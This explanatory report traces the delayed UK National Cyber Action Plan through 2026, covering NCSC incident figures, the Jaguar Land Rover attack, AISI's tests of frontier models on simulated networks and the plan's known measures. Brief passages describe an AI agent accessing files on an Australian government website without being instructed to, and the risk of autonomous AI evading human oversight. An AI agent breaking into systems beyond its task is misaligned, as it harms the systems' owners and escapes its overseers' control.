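# The United Kingdom's National Cyber Action Plan

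## What the plan is, what was said on 12 October 2026, and where it stands

The National Cyber Action Plan is the British government's plan for defending the country's whole economy against hackers, whether they work for a hostile state or for money. As of 6 December 2026, the government has not published it. In the latest official statement on the plan, a press release of 3 December, the Cabinet Office promised that the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, would launch it the following week (*Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026).

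Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, had set out the plan's three aims at the annual cyber security conference in April: to tackle a growing threat, make the country as a whole more resilient, and help Britain's cyber security industry add to economic growth. He said government could set standards, share intelligence and give guidance, but could not take the decisions that each business had to take for itself. That is presumably why Jarvis (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, a written answer to Parliament six days later, called the plan "business-first". Officials consulted more than 500 businesses and other organisations while drafting it, according to the government's April press release, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.

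Unlike a strategy, which can stop at aims and a general approach, an action plan should also state what will happen, how, and by when. In *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, published by the cyber security news site The Record, Martin (2026) cited unnamed people who expect the critical details to be in the plan's implementation schedule. If they are right, the speeches and press releases so far contain little of what a company or critic would most want to check.

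Ministers have named only a few measures as part of the plan. One is the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a voluntary public commitment by organisations to take three security actions. Two others address ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data so they can demand money. They would ban public bodies and operators of essential infrastructure from paying ransoms, and require medium and large organisations to report attacks. Both need legislation, which the Cabinet Office intends to include in a separate National Security Bill, so publishing the plan will not bring either into force. According to press reports, the plan has three pillars (Threat, Growth and Resilience), but the government has not disclosed its full contents.

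### Plans with similar names

The Government Cyber Action Plan, published on 6 January 2026, is a separate document that covers the government's own computer systems and the public services that run on them. Ministers presented it to both Houses that day, according to UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026). The accompanying press release, *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*, put its cost at £210 million and announced a Government Cyber Unit to coordinate the work across departments. The National Cyber Action Plan covers every kind of organisation, including shops, manufacturers and utilities. From here on, "the plan" means the national one.

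A third document with a similar name, *A UK Cyber Growth Action Plan* (Cooper, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025), made recommendations to government and industry on how the British cyber security sector could grow. It is an independent report, not government policy, but Narayan (2026), then a junior technology minister, told Parliament in February that officials were working to incorporate its recommendations into the National Cyber Action Plan.

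### Four terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that an attacker can use. The usual remedy is a patch, a corrected piece of software, but the flaw stays open in each affected organisation until that organisation installs it. The most prized flaws are "zero-days", which the software's makers do not yet know about and for which no patch exists.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a group that changes every few months. In April the obvious example was Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Jarvis told the CYBERUK audience that it had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems during testing, and that some of the critical flaws had escaped human experts and automated tools for more than two decades. Attackers and defenders can both use that ability, but attackers gain more at first because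 they need only one working flaw and can use it the same day, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get it installed everywhere. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, official guidance for organisations in Northern Ireland, also distinguishes between the near term, in which AI makes attacks easier and faster, and a later period in which it could greatly improve defences.

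An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent may search the web, write a program, run it, look at the result and try something else. Agents bring two dangers. A criminal or hostile state can use one to attack a target, and an agent can also break into a system that nobody told it to attack, because that seemed a way to finish its task. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) describes a case that many people had in mind in October, in which an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI accessed files on an Australian government website in June while researching health statistics. Ministers have presented the plan mainly as an answer to the first danger, and it is unclear whether it will also deal with the second.

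*Critical national infrastructure* is the set of systems on which essential services such as energy, water, health and transport depend. The Cabinet Office gives power stations and transport hubs as examples. The government will tell organisations that they are included but, for security reasons, will not publish a definitive list, according to a BBC report quoted in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

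### The announcement of 12 October

Kanishka Narayan, by then Minister for Artificial Intelligence with a seat at the cabinet table, gave a speech on 12 October at Base One, Imperial College London's space for science and technology ventures. The government issued a press release the same day, and Narayan made a written statement (HCWS357) to the House of Commons. Baroness Twycross, a Cabinet Office minister, made the same statement in the House of Lords.

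In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that Britain needs expert institutions as well as new laws to cope with AI. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate began to remedy this, though it had only four inspectors for thousands of mills. He also warned that a breach of Britain's own cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable", as Carrillo reported, and told AI developers not to release a system whose risks they cannot adequately control.

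The written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), is the better guide to the policy itself. The measures it lists differ a good deal in how firm they are.

The most concrete is an "urgent extension" of a programme that uses frontier AI to find and close weaknesses in government systems before attackers get to them. Two pilots had already found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (stores of program code) across 18 departments. On that date, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that examines the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, was also testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan told the House that the government had spent the previous weeks in talks with AI companies and the United States government to keep the institute's access to such models before their release.

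The statement's other commitments are preparatory. Near the top, Narayan promised to "establish a specialist capability" for major incidents involving AI agents, but the detailed passage further down commits the government only to "developing our plans" for a response, together with AISI, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber security and helps to handle serious incidents. Ministers were also "considering" additions, such as a way to identify and report near misses, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law for essential and digital services that was then before the House of Lords. The Cabinet Office's press release that day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), adds that these additions could cover "loss of control",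 in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. Finally, the government undertook to "explore" how British expertise in hardware could help with verification, meaning independent checks on what developers claim about how they built and tested their systems. It said details of this work would follow in the coming months.

The plan appears only near the end of the written statement, in a passage on every business's duty to protect itself. Narayan called it "upcoming" and gave no date. He wrote that the Security Minister would use it to outline the government's approach to cyber security "for the age of AI", and that it would come with a national call to action for all organisations.

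The measures in the statement were announced alongside the plan, and that passage does not make any of them officially part of it. Some may appear in the published text, since the subjects overlap, but the hardening programme, at least, is more closely tied to the other plan, because the experts who ran the programme's pilots work in the Government Cyber Unit. The call to action is the only item in the October statement that Narayan placed inside the National Cyber Action Plan.

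Some of the coverage confused the plan with the new measures Narayan announced. Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026), an edited version of a report from the news agency PTI, lists the plan among those measures in its summary. The key points at the head of the same article describe it as "in the pipeline", which is correct. By October, ministers had been promising the plan, under various names, for seventeen months.

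### From a strategy due in 2025 to a plan due in December 2026

The document began as an update to the National Cyber Strategy 2022. The government first promised it on 7 May 2025 at the CYBERUK conference in Manchester, soon after serious cyber incidents at the retailers M&S, the Co-op and Harrods. In his speech there, *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, Pat McFadden said the government would publish a new National Cyber Strategy "later this year" (McFadden, 2025). He was then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the minister who leads the Cabinet Office, so this was an official commitment, but the government did not publish the strategy by the end of 2025.

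During that wait the strategy became an action plan. The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis*, from July 2026, says only that the change happened "by April 2026", but other evidence puts it earlier. In September 2025 Cooper and colleagues were still writing about a "refreshed national cyber strategy". An online index entry for Hansard's *National Infrastructure* (2025), the record of Commons questions to Jarvis on 4 December, lists "national cyber action plan" as a topic, though the indexers may have added it later. ThreatBeat's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* is stronger evidence. It reproduces a January 2026 report from The Record, which says the relaunched strategy "will be called a National Cyber Action Plan" and would appear later that year. The new name was therefore in use by January, and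 perhaps a month earlier.

The plan was next expected at CYBERUK 2026, held in Glasgow in April. That expectation comes from *Government reinforces its message that there's no excuse for failing to address*, a note by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, and not from a minister. At the conference on 22 April, Jarvis promised to publish the plan "this summer", and he repeated this in a written answer to Parliament on 28 April.

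Several unnamed sources told The Record that the plan had been due for publication on a Monday in early July, apparently the 6th, and that the government postponed it after Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister and the Labour Party prepared to choose a new leader. A spokesperson said the government remained committed to publishing the plan but did not give a new date. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026) summarises a government paper of 14 July that still listed the plan as forthcoming.

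Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer later that month and broke up the department that had run cyber policy since 2023. But he kept Liz Lloyd, the minister for cyber security, in government, and she too had promised the plan for the summer, according to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026). The plan did not appear that summer, and by 12 October the government described it only as "upcoming".

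On 26 November Martin, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials had planned to publish the plan in mid-November, had missed that date for unclear reasons, and were now aiming for 9 December. The government's spokesperson declined to discuss the timing and repeated that ministers were committed to publication.

Until then, only anonymous sources had named a specific day, and ministers speaking on the record had given only a season or the end of a year. In its press release of 3 December, the Cabinet Office wrote that the plan would appear "later this month" and that Jarvis would launch it "next week", which means the week of Monday 7 December. The reported date of 9 December is the Wednesday of that week, but the government has not confirmed the day.

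## The attacks the plan is meant to answer

When Dan Jarvis promised the plan in April, he cited the NCSC's count of more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, over twice the previous total. He also cited an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, comparing the damage to hundreds of masked criminals smashing up dealerships and driving off with the cars. AI, he said, was automating attacks and lowering the barrier to entry. But the count and the Jaguar Land Rover attack both date from 2025, before the release of the AI models that now worry ministers, and the NCSC's annual count has since fallen by more than half. The evidence about AI is newer and comes from laboratory tests, an official forecast and a few months of observed attacks in the autumn of 2026.

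### How an attack proceeds, and what AI changes

An intruder normally has to find a weakness, get in, spread through the network, and then steal or disrupt something.

The search often starts with a scan of the internet for machines that respond to outsiders, such as a company's website or the gateway its staff use to log in from home. Many of these machines reveal what software they run, and sometimes which version. The attacker can look that version up in public lists of known vulnerabilities and, if the owner has not installed the patch, may be able to use an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) written by someone else. Finding a new flaw is much harder and used to take a specialist weeks or months of reading code.

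This is the step that AI has changed most clearly. A frontier model can search a large program for mistakes far faster than a person, and at a falling cost. It can also compare a patched program with the old version to work out what the patch fixed, so every published fix gives attackers a clue about how to break into systems that don't have it yet. As evidence of the pace, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has pointed to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Its developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Because defenders fixed these flaws, the figure shows how much there is to find, not how much criminals have used.

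*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Intruders exploited an internet-facing application, sent phishing messages to trick staff into giving something away, logged in with a valid account they had no right to use, or exploited a remote access service. AI helps with some of these methods more than others. It can write a convincing message in fluent English, adapted to the recipient's job, for almost nothing. Writing one used to take time and some command of the language. AI is much less help to a criminal who has already bought a working password.

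The intruder now controls one ordinary computer or account, which is seldom worth much alone. To do serious harm, he has to look for stored passwords, badly configured servers and accounts with wider powers, and move from machine to machine until he reaches the systems that control all the others. This has traditionally been slow work for a skilled person, because every network is different and the attacker has to improvise. An AI agent could do much of it without rest and in many networks at once. If it did so reliably, a gang would need fewer experts and could attack more victims.

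How an attack ends depends on the attacker's purpose. A ransomware gang copies valuable data, tries to destroy the backups, encrypts what remains and demands money. A spy copies data and tries to stay hidden, while a state preparing for sabotage may keep its access for later. AI can quickly find the most valuable stolen files, but it makes little difference to encryption, which ordinary software already does in minutes or hours.

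The NCSC's overall view fits this uneven picture. In NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its latest annual review, the agency expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but thinks it unlikely to change what attackers want. (An AI agent that breaks in without instructions, as in the Australian case in June, is a separate problem.)

### What AISI's tests measure

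AISI has tried to measure how many of these steps a model can carry out by itself. Ministers have not named this testing as part of the plan.

AISI uses two main kinds of test. In the simpler kind, researchers give the model a self-contained puzzle, such as a program with a flaw in it, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves a hidden piece of text. These puzzles range from beginner to expert level and test particular skills. A real attack requires many skills in the right order, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, so AISI also builds simulated networks. An attack on one of them, which imitates a company's network, takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

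In April 2026 AISI reported that a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had solved about seven in ten of the expert-level puzzles. The model also took over the whole simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A person with little training could not have done this in any reasonable time, so the result supports the claim that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs.

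The test is weaker evidence about attacks on a well-run organisation. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI said it could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. But the scores are eight months old, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

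### What the NCSC's figures count

Laboratory scores show what is possible, but the main official source on what has happened in Britain is the NCSC's record of the incidents it handles. This record is easy to misread because the agency has published several similar figures for different periods.

The NCSC sorts incidents by severity and calls those in the top three categories "nationally significant". The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) describes these as incidents that caused sustained disruption to essential services or affected national security. The "highly significant" incidents among them have a serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. Their number rose by 50% in the year to August 2025.

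The figure Jarvis quoted is from the same year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents, up from 89 the year before. They made up 48% of everything its incident team handled, which Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) called a record high. In its next annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC counted only 80.

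Horne gave a figure for infrastructure alone in a lecture on 17 June 2026 at RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London: hostile states were behind 75% of cyber attacks on it. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the lecture, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) gives the exact period the figure covers.

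| Period | What the NCSC counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | Nationally significant incidents | 204 of 429 handled | Infosecurity Magazine |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | Nationally significant incidents | 80 of 337 handled | Constantin |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | Incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it | More than 200, about 75% with suspected links to states | RUSI |

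The fall from 204 to 80 is hard to reconcile with what Horne said halfway through the year. In April 2026 he told the CYBERUK conference that the country was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the rate had held fairly steady since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate the NCSC would have reached 80 before the end of January. Horne may have been repeating the older average, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents. A change in classification would explain why the total number of incidents handled fell by only about a fifth while the number in the top categories fell by about three fifths. A real drop in serious attacks is also possible. The two annual totals are therefore poor evidence of a trend in either direction, and "over 200 a year" is out of date as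 the current rate.

The infrastructure figure is also a little over 200, but it includes less serious incidents, so it can exceed the 80 nationally significant ones recorded over a mostly overlapping period. It also covers suppliers and other supporting organisations, so it does not mean that hackers got into power stations or hospitals 200 times.

The link to states is the NCSC's judgement. Attackers hide their location, borrow one another's tools and sometimes work both for a government and for themselves, and the NCSC cannot publish all its reasons because it relies on secret intelligence. Reuters (2026), reporting on the lecture, noted that China, Russia and Iran had each denied earlier British accusations. Still, three quarters is a large share, and it helps explain why ministers treat the security of private companies as a matter of national defence. The NCSC's annual review calls China's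 activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to Britain, and Russia the most audacious threat. It includes a case study of an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the European Union blamed on a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. Constantin reported the NCSC's estimate that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded.

All these counts leave out many attacks. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases, but its figures exclude any that nobody noticed or reported. The plan's compulsory ransomware reporting would fill some of that gap if it became law. The agency's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a possible break-in in the same year. Signing up to it is one of the actions in the plan's Cyber Resilience Pledge.

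### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows how one intrusion can hurt thousands of businesses that were not themselves hacked. The company shut down its computer systems at the start of September 2025 to contain the attack. Modern car factories need these systems to order parts, track them and direct them to the right place on the line, so production stopped. It restarted in stages from 8 October, about five weeks later.

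The stoppage quickly affected suppliers because carmakers keep few parts in stock. Suppliers deliver parts shortly before the factory needs them, which saves money in normal times but means that orders stop almost as soon as production does. Small manufacturers that sold mainly to Jaguar Land Rover still had to pay wages and rent. Dealers also suffered, as did local businesses that depend on factory workers' spending.

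The best-known estimate of the damage is £1.9 billion, published in October 2025 by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body with roots in the insurance industry that grades cyber incidents by their financial effect. The figure covers the loss to the whole British economy, and more than half of it fell on Jaguar Land Rover itself. The centre judged that the attack had affected more than 5,000 organisations. To reach the figure, it modelled the lost production and its effects on suppliers and dealers. Part of the figure was a forecast, because the centre assumed that the company would not recover fully until January 2026. It gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that the result depended heavily on how fast production recovered.

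Jaguar Land Rover's own figure is much smaller, about £196 million, but it covers only the company's direct costs from the attack. It leaves out lost car production and suppliers' lost income, which were most of what made the incident a national problem. Constantin reported that the NCSC says the attack contributed to the British economy's weak growth of 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. The agency also cites government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at £14.7 billion a year. The larger estimate for this attack is about an eighth of that, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates were made with different methods.

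The attack is relevant to the plan because of the economic losses it caused. If AI allowed more groups to carry out attacks of this kind, total losses could grow even if no single attack became more sophisticated. The attack is not evidence of what AI can do, since Jarvis described it as a crime and did not say that the attackers had used AI, and it happened seven months before Anthropic revealed Mythos.

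### The forecast for 2028

The NCSC expects something like that to happen. In the annual review, the agency called it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. It also thinks China, Russia and other states are highly likely to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. NCSC's press release *Cyber chief* (2026) gives the timing of attacks on infrastructure as within two years.

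These phrases have fairly exact meanings in British intelligence work. On analysts' standard scale, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%, and "likely" means 55% to 75%. ABC News' headline, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), presented the forecast as a certainty. The forecast is also narrower than it sounds, since a single ransomware attack would fulfil it, even if the attack failed. In his June lecture, Horne had made a broader prediction with less confidence, and it would matter much more if it came true. He said attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure.

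Both predictions rest on the same argument about neglected equipment. Horne says the danger lies in existing weaknesses rather than in new kinds of attack invented by AI. For decades, he says, organisations have done "tech on the cheap" by delaying upgrades and running systems that their makers no longer support. Engineers call the resulting backlog of repairs "technical debt". Much of it did little visible harm while attackers had limited time and had to choose their targets. A hospital or water company with an old, unpatched server might escape attack for years because no skilled person had got round to it. Once software can search everywhere with little effort, attackers are much less likely to overlook such systems.

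The NCSC's casework supports the first half of this argument. Martin reported that even hackers linked to states often got in through internet-facing applications and flaws for which a patch had long been available. Organisations have a financial reason to leave such flaws open, because fixing them costs money now and the attack it would prevent may never come. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, argued in 2025 that the industry already knew how to build secure products but had too little commercial incentive to do so.

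The second half, that attackers will exploit the backlog on a large scale, was still a prediction when the review came out. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. But Martin noted on 3 November that experts had seen a surge in vulnerabilities discovered without a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC also believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the systems under attack and can monitor and change them. It says they will need investment and clear direction to use that advantage.

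### What AI-assisted attacks looked like in autumn 2026

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, as the cyber security news site CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

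This finding shows that more attackers are using AI, which fits the official warning about speed and cost. But they are using methods that organisations already know how to stop, and that weakens another part of the official alarm. *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, likewise argues that basic measures remain the best way to repel many commodity attacks, which are mass-produced and rely on widely available tools.

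There are two reasons for caution. First, a victim's records show what an intruder did but often not whether a person or a machine decided to do it, so the NCSC may miss some AI-assisted attacks, and it is most likely to miss the most skilful ones. Second, "good practice" is a lot to require when, by the NCSC's own account, many organisations in the country have put it off for years. An organisation running software that its maker has abandoned often cannot patch it, because nobody will write the patch. It has to replace the system or disconnect it from the internet, and either can take years in a factory or hospital.

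## What is known of the plan's contents

The NCSC says good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw this autumn, so a lot depends on how the government intends to get organisations to adopt it. The plan was still unpublished on 6 December 2026, and there is no public list of its actions or account of who would carry most of them out, by when or with what money. The available information comes from official statements that name some of the contents and from reports in The Record that rely on unnamed people.

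### What ministers have put on the record

The three aims that Jarvis gave in April (tackling the threat, strengthening resilience, and using the cyber security industry to help the economy grow) had changed little in a year. In May 2025, when the document was still going to be a strategy, McFadden had spoken of "threats, security and growth". On 5 March 2026, Jarvis gave MPs nearly the same list as in April, in an answer that the parliamentary site Westminster Brief reproduces. The one change is from "security" to "resilience", which is slightly wider because security is mostly about keeping intruders out, while resilience includes how soon an organisation can work again after one gets in (Jaguar Land Rover took about five weeks to restart production).

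On 4 December 2025 Jarvis told the Commons that the government had "engaged with over 400 stakeholders" on a "business-first national cyber action plan", according to Westminster Brief. The new name was therefore in use by then. By April the number of stakeholders had passed 500. These figures do not show what the organisations asked for or whether officials took their advice.

The government has also promised a "national call to action" for all organisations, but has not published what it will ask of them. Ministers have already made two similar appeals, both voluntary. In April Jarvis and the technology secretary wrote an open letter urging businesses to take specific steps, and in March Jarvis told MPs about "Lock the door", a campaign of practical security advice, as Westminster Brief records. A third appeal would need something extra, such as money, a deadline or a penalty, to reach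 the organisations that ignored the first two.

The plan's most certain contents are the two ransomware measures, the Cyber Resilience Pledge, and £90 million of support, mainly for smaller businesses. Jarvis said in April that the plan would give details of the pledge and the money. The Cabinet Office said on 3 December that the ransomware measures were part of the plan and that there would be more.

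None of these is an AI measure, although ministers have presented the plan as a response to AI. The government paper that MLex summarised in July also linked the plan to attacks that frontier AI has made faster and larger. The AI projects that ministers have announced so far, including Cyber Shield, a programme to defend important networks with AI agents, come from October's Budget or Narayan's statement. They are not yet known to be part of the plan, though the published version may well include them.

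| Item | Standing on 6 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aims of tackling the threat, resilience and growth | Official | Jarvis |
| Ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure; compulsory reporting by medium and large organisations | Official, but needs legislation | Cabinet Office |
| Cyber Resilience Pledge and £90 million of support | Official | Jarvis |
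| National call to action | Official, contents unpublished | Narayan |
| Pillars named Threat, Growth and Resilience | Reported, from unnamed sources | Martin |
| Focus on the near, mid and far spaces of cyberspace | Reported, from unnamed sources | Martin |
| National Cyber Defence Capability | An official project, but not officially part of the plan | The Record |
| Cyber Shield | Announced in October's Budget, not officially part of the plan | Cabinet Office |

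### The reported pillars

The pillars that The Record reported in July and again in November match Jarvis's aims almost word for word. This match makes the report believable but is weak confirmation, because anyone who had heard the April speech could have guessed the names. The unnamed sources add only that the three aims are also the plan's main headings.

There is better evidence for one of those headings, growth. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues wrote that their independent report focused on "the growth pillar of the refreshed national cyber strategy". The government had supported their work, so they probably knew the outline of the strategy it was meant to inform. Growth therefore seems to have been a pillar ten months before The Record's sources mentioned it.

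The headings reveal little about what will go under them. The pledge and the help for smaller businesses fit most naturally under Resilience. The ransom ban could go under Threat, since its purpose is to cut off criminals' income. That leaves Growth without any measure that ministers have named. (The government also calls the pledge a "central pillar" of the plan, as Martin noted, but that is presumably a figure of speech and not a fourth heading.)

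### The near, mid and far spaces

The Record's sources also expect the plan to draw on the three-part division of cyberspace that Richard Horne used in his lecture at RUSI in June. Horne called for a "full court press" across all three parts. The term comes from basketball, where it means challenging the other team over the whole court instead of waiting near one's own basket.

The near space is an organisation's own systems. Horne asked company boards to understand what they have exposed to attackers, defend it, and be ready to respond when someone gets in, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For example, a water company defends the near space when it finds an old remote access server that the maker no longer supports and takes it off the internet. Outsiders can't easily do this for the company, because they do not know what the server is for or what would stop working without it.

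The mid space is the infrastructure that everyone shares, such as cloud services, telecoms networks and widely used software. Attackers use it too, and can rent servers from the same companies as their victims or hide malicious code in free software that thousands of firms build into their own products. A defence here can protect many people at once. For example, Jarvis said in December 2025 that the telecoms company BT, working with the NCSC, had blocked almost a billion attempts to reach malicious content in six months. A provider can do this by checking the web addresses that customers' devices request against a list of known malicious ones and refusing to connect them. The total, about 5.5 million a day, counts blocked attempts rather than attacks, so one person clicking the same bad link three times could add three to it.

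Horne called the far space "the adversaries' home turf". Britain and its allies act there through spying, sanctions, police work and their own hacking operations. The Cabinet Office says the government has imposed sanctions on 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. The sanctions freeze any assets within Britain's reach and generally make it an offence to send these people money, so a company that pays one of them a ransom may itself break the law.

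The three spaces only partly match the three pillars. Near corresponds roughly to Resilience and far to Threat, but the mid space belongs partly to both, and none of the spaces corresponds to Growth. In July, The Record's sources expected Horne's framing to shape the plan's "structure". By November they expected it to shape "the areas it focuses on", a more cautious wording that is easier to reconcile with three pillars that have other names. The link between the lecture and the plan rests on unnamed sources.

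If they are right, the plan can add most in the mid space. Horne said that most of it was "in private hands" and that the government would work with providers to strengthen it and disrupt attackers there. The measures officially in the plan cover little of this work. They mostly concern organisations that hackers might attack, not the cloud and telecoms companies whose services hackers pass through to reach them.

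### The National Cyber Defence Capability

Horne said the NCSC was working towards a National Cyber Defence Capability that would "join up intelligence and actions" across all three spaces in real time. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, had announced the blueprint three weeks earlier in the agency's first annual lecture, at Bletchley Park. The Indian news site ThePrint published the text as *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). The system would use AI agents to identify threats to critical national infrastructure and should be running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

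Joining up could make responses faster. Suppose GCHQ learns that a gang has set up a new server to control hacked computers. Someone at the agency has to decide how much to reveal, then write and send a warning, and each company acts on it at its own pace. In a joined-up system, software might pass the server's address straight to telecoms companies, which would block traffic to it. Any organisation whose machines had already contacted the server would get an alert within minutes. Information from the far space would lead to action in the mid and near spaces before the gang had time to move.

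Speed also creates problems. When a server is blocked, the gang using it learns that somebody has found it, and GCHQ may lose a valuable source. A system that acts in seconds leaves little time to weigh that risk. An AI agent could also block the wrong address within seconds and cut customers off from a legitimate service. Private companies own most of the mid space, so they would have to trust instructions without being able to check the secret information behind them.

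No minister has said that the capability is part of the plan, and Jarvis's April speech suggests a separate timetable. He promised the plan "this summer" but said the government would set out its agenda for AI-powered national defence "in due course". Computer Weekly called the GCHQ project a "national cyber shield", and the Cyber Shield that received £60 million in October is probably the same project or its first stage.

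### What the growth aim could cover

Growth, one of the plan's three aims, mainly concerns companies that sell cyber security, such as firms that test clients' networks, make software to detect intruders or help after an attack. McFadden said in 2025 that Britain had more than 2,000 such businesses, with about 67,000 jobs and over £13 billion in annual revenue, and was the world's third largest exporter of cyber security products and services. He compared the opportunity to Lloyd's of London, which built a business on insuring other countries' ships.

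A year later the science and technology department, DSIT (2026), put revenue at £14.7 billion, up 11%, with 2,300 new jobs. The estimated yearly cost of cyber attacks is coincidentally the same figure. McFadden had reported 6,000 new jobs the year before, so hiring slowed sharply even as sales rose. If the plan sets a growth target, it will matter whether the target is for revenue, exports or jobs.

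The 2025 report by Cooper and colleagues is the best guide to what the pillar might contain, since Narayan told Parliament in February that officials were working its nine recommendations into the plan. One theme is "informed demand", meaning customers who know enough about security to ask for it and to judge what they are buying. Otherwise, firms with good products struggle to charge more than firms with bad ones, because buyers cannot tell the products apart. The report also favours concentrating on chosen technologies and clarifying which part of government does what.

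Informed demand would support both growth and resilience. A company that signs the pledge agrees to require a basic security certificate from its suppliers, and some of those suppliers will pay a security firm to help them get it. But the two aims can also conflict. The Cabinet Office wants smaller businesses to have access to expert services from the NCSC, and a free public service may take customers from private firms that sell something similar.

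The government could also count existing projects towards the growth aim instead of adding new ones. McFadden mentioned £1 billion for Golden Valley, a campus near GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham that he expected to create 12,000 jobs, and £7 million for a laboratory that studies the security of AI.

### The five pillars of 2022

The National Cyber Strategy 2022, which the plan replaces, had five pillars. The first was to strengthen the country's cyber skills, research and companies. The others were to build a resilient and prosperous digital economy, take the lead in vital technologies, extend British influence abroad, and detect, disrupt and deter adversaries.

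Four of these have an obvious place in the reported structure. Resilience keeps its own pillar, and work against adversaries becomes Threat. Skills, companies and technologies could go under Growth, although that would treat them mainly as a source of income, whereas the old strategy also valued them as a source of national power. British influence abroad has no heading of its own. Sanctions and joint operations with allies would fit under Threat, so the missing heading does not show that the government is giving up this work. Other work is harder to place, such as the £8 million that McFadden promised in 2025 for Ukraine's cyber defences.

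The new grouping suits a plan that ministers call "business-first", but the old headings were not clearly the problem. Jamie MacColl and Joseph Jarnecki, researchers at RUSI, argued in a February report that Britain's approach had failed to keep up with the threat despite "strong institutional foundations", and they agreed with the government on that point, according to RUSI's *UK government must get its hands dirty on security, report says* (2026). If the institutions were sound but the results fell short, the problem probably lay more in what the government did, and how fast, than in how it grouped its aims.

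### Why the schedule matters most

The practical reason for replacing a strategy with an action plan is that Parliament and the public can check the government's progress against a schedule, whereas it is hard to show that a government has failed to make the country more resilient.

The separate plan for the government's own systems offers an example of such a schedule. Its first phase runs to April 2027, its second from then until 2029, and its third after that, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), a law firm's guide. The government admits at the start of the plan that it will miss its earlier target of making all its organisations resilient by 2030, according to techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security* (2026). The 2030 date made the shortfall visible but did not prevent it, so a schedule also needs owners and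 budgets, and preferably earlier deadlines that expose a delay while there is time to correct it.

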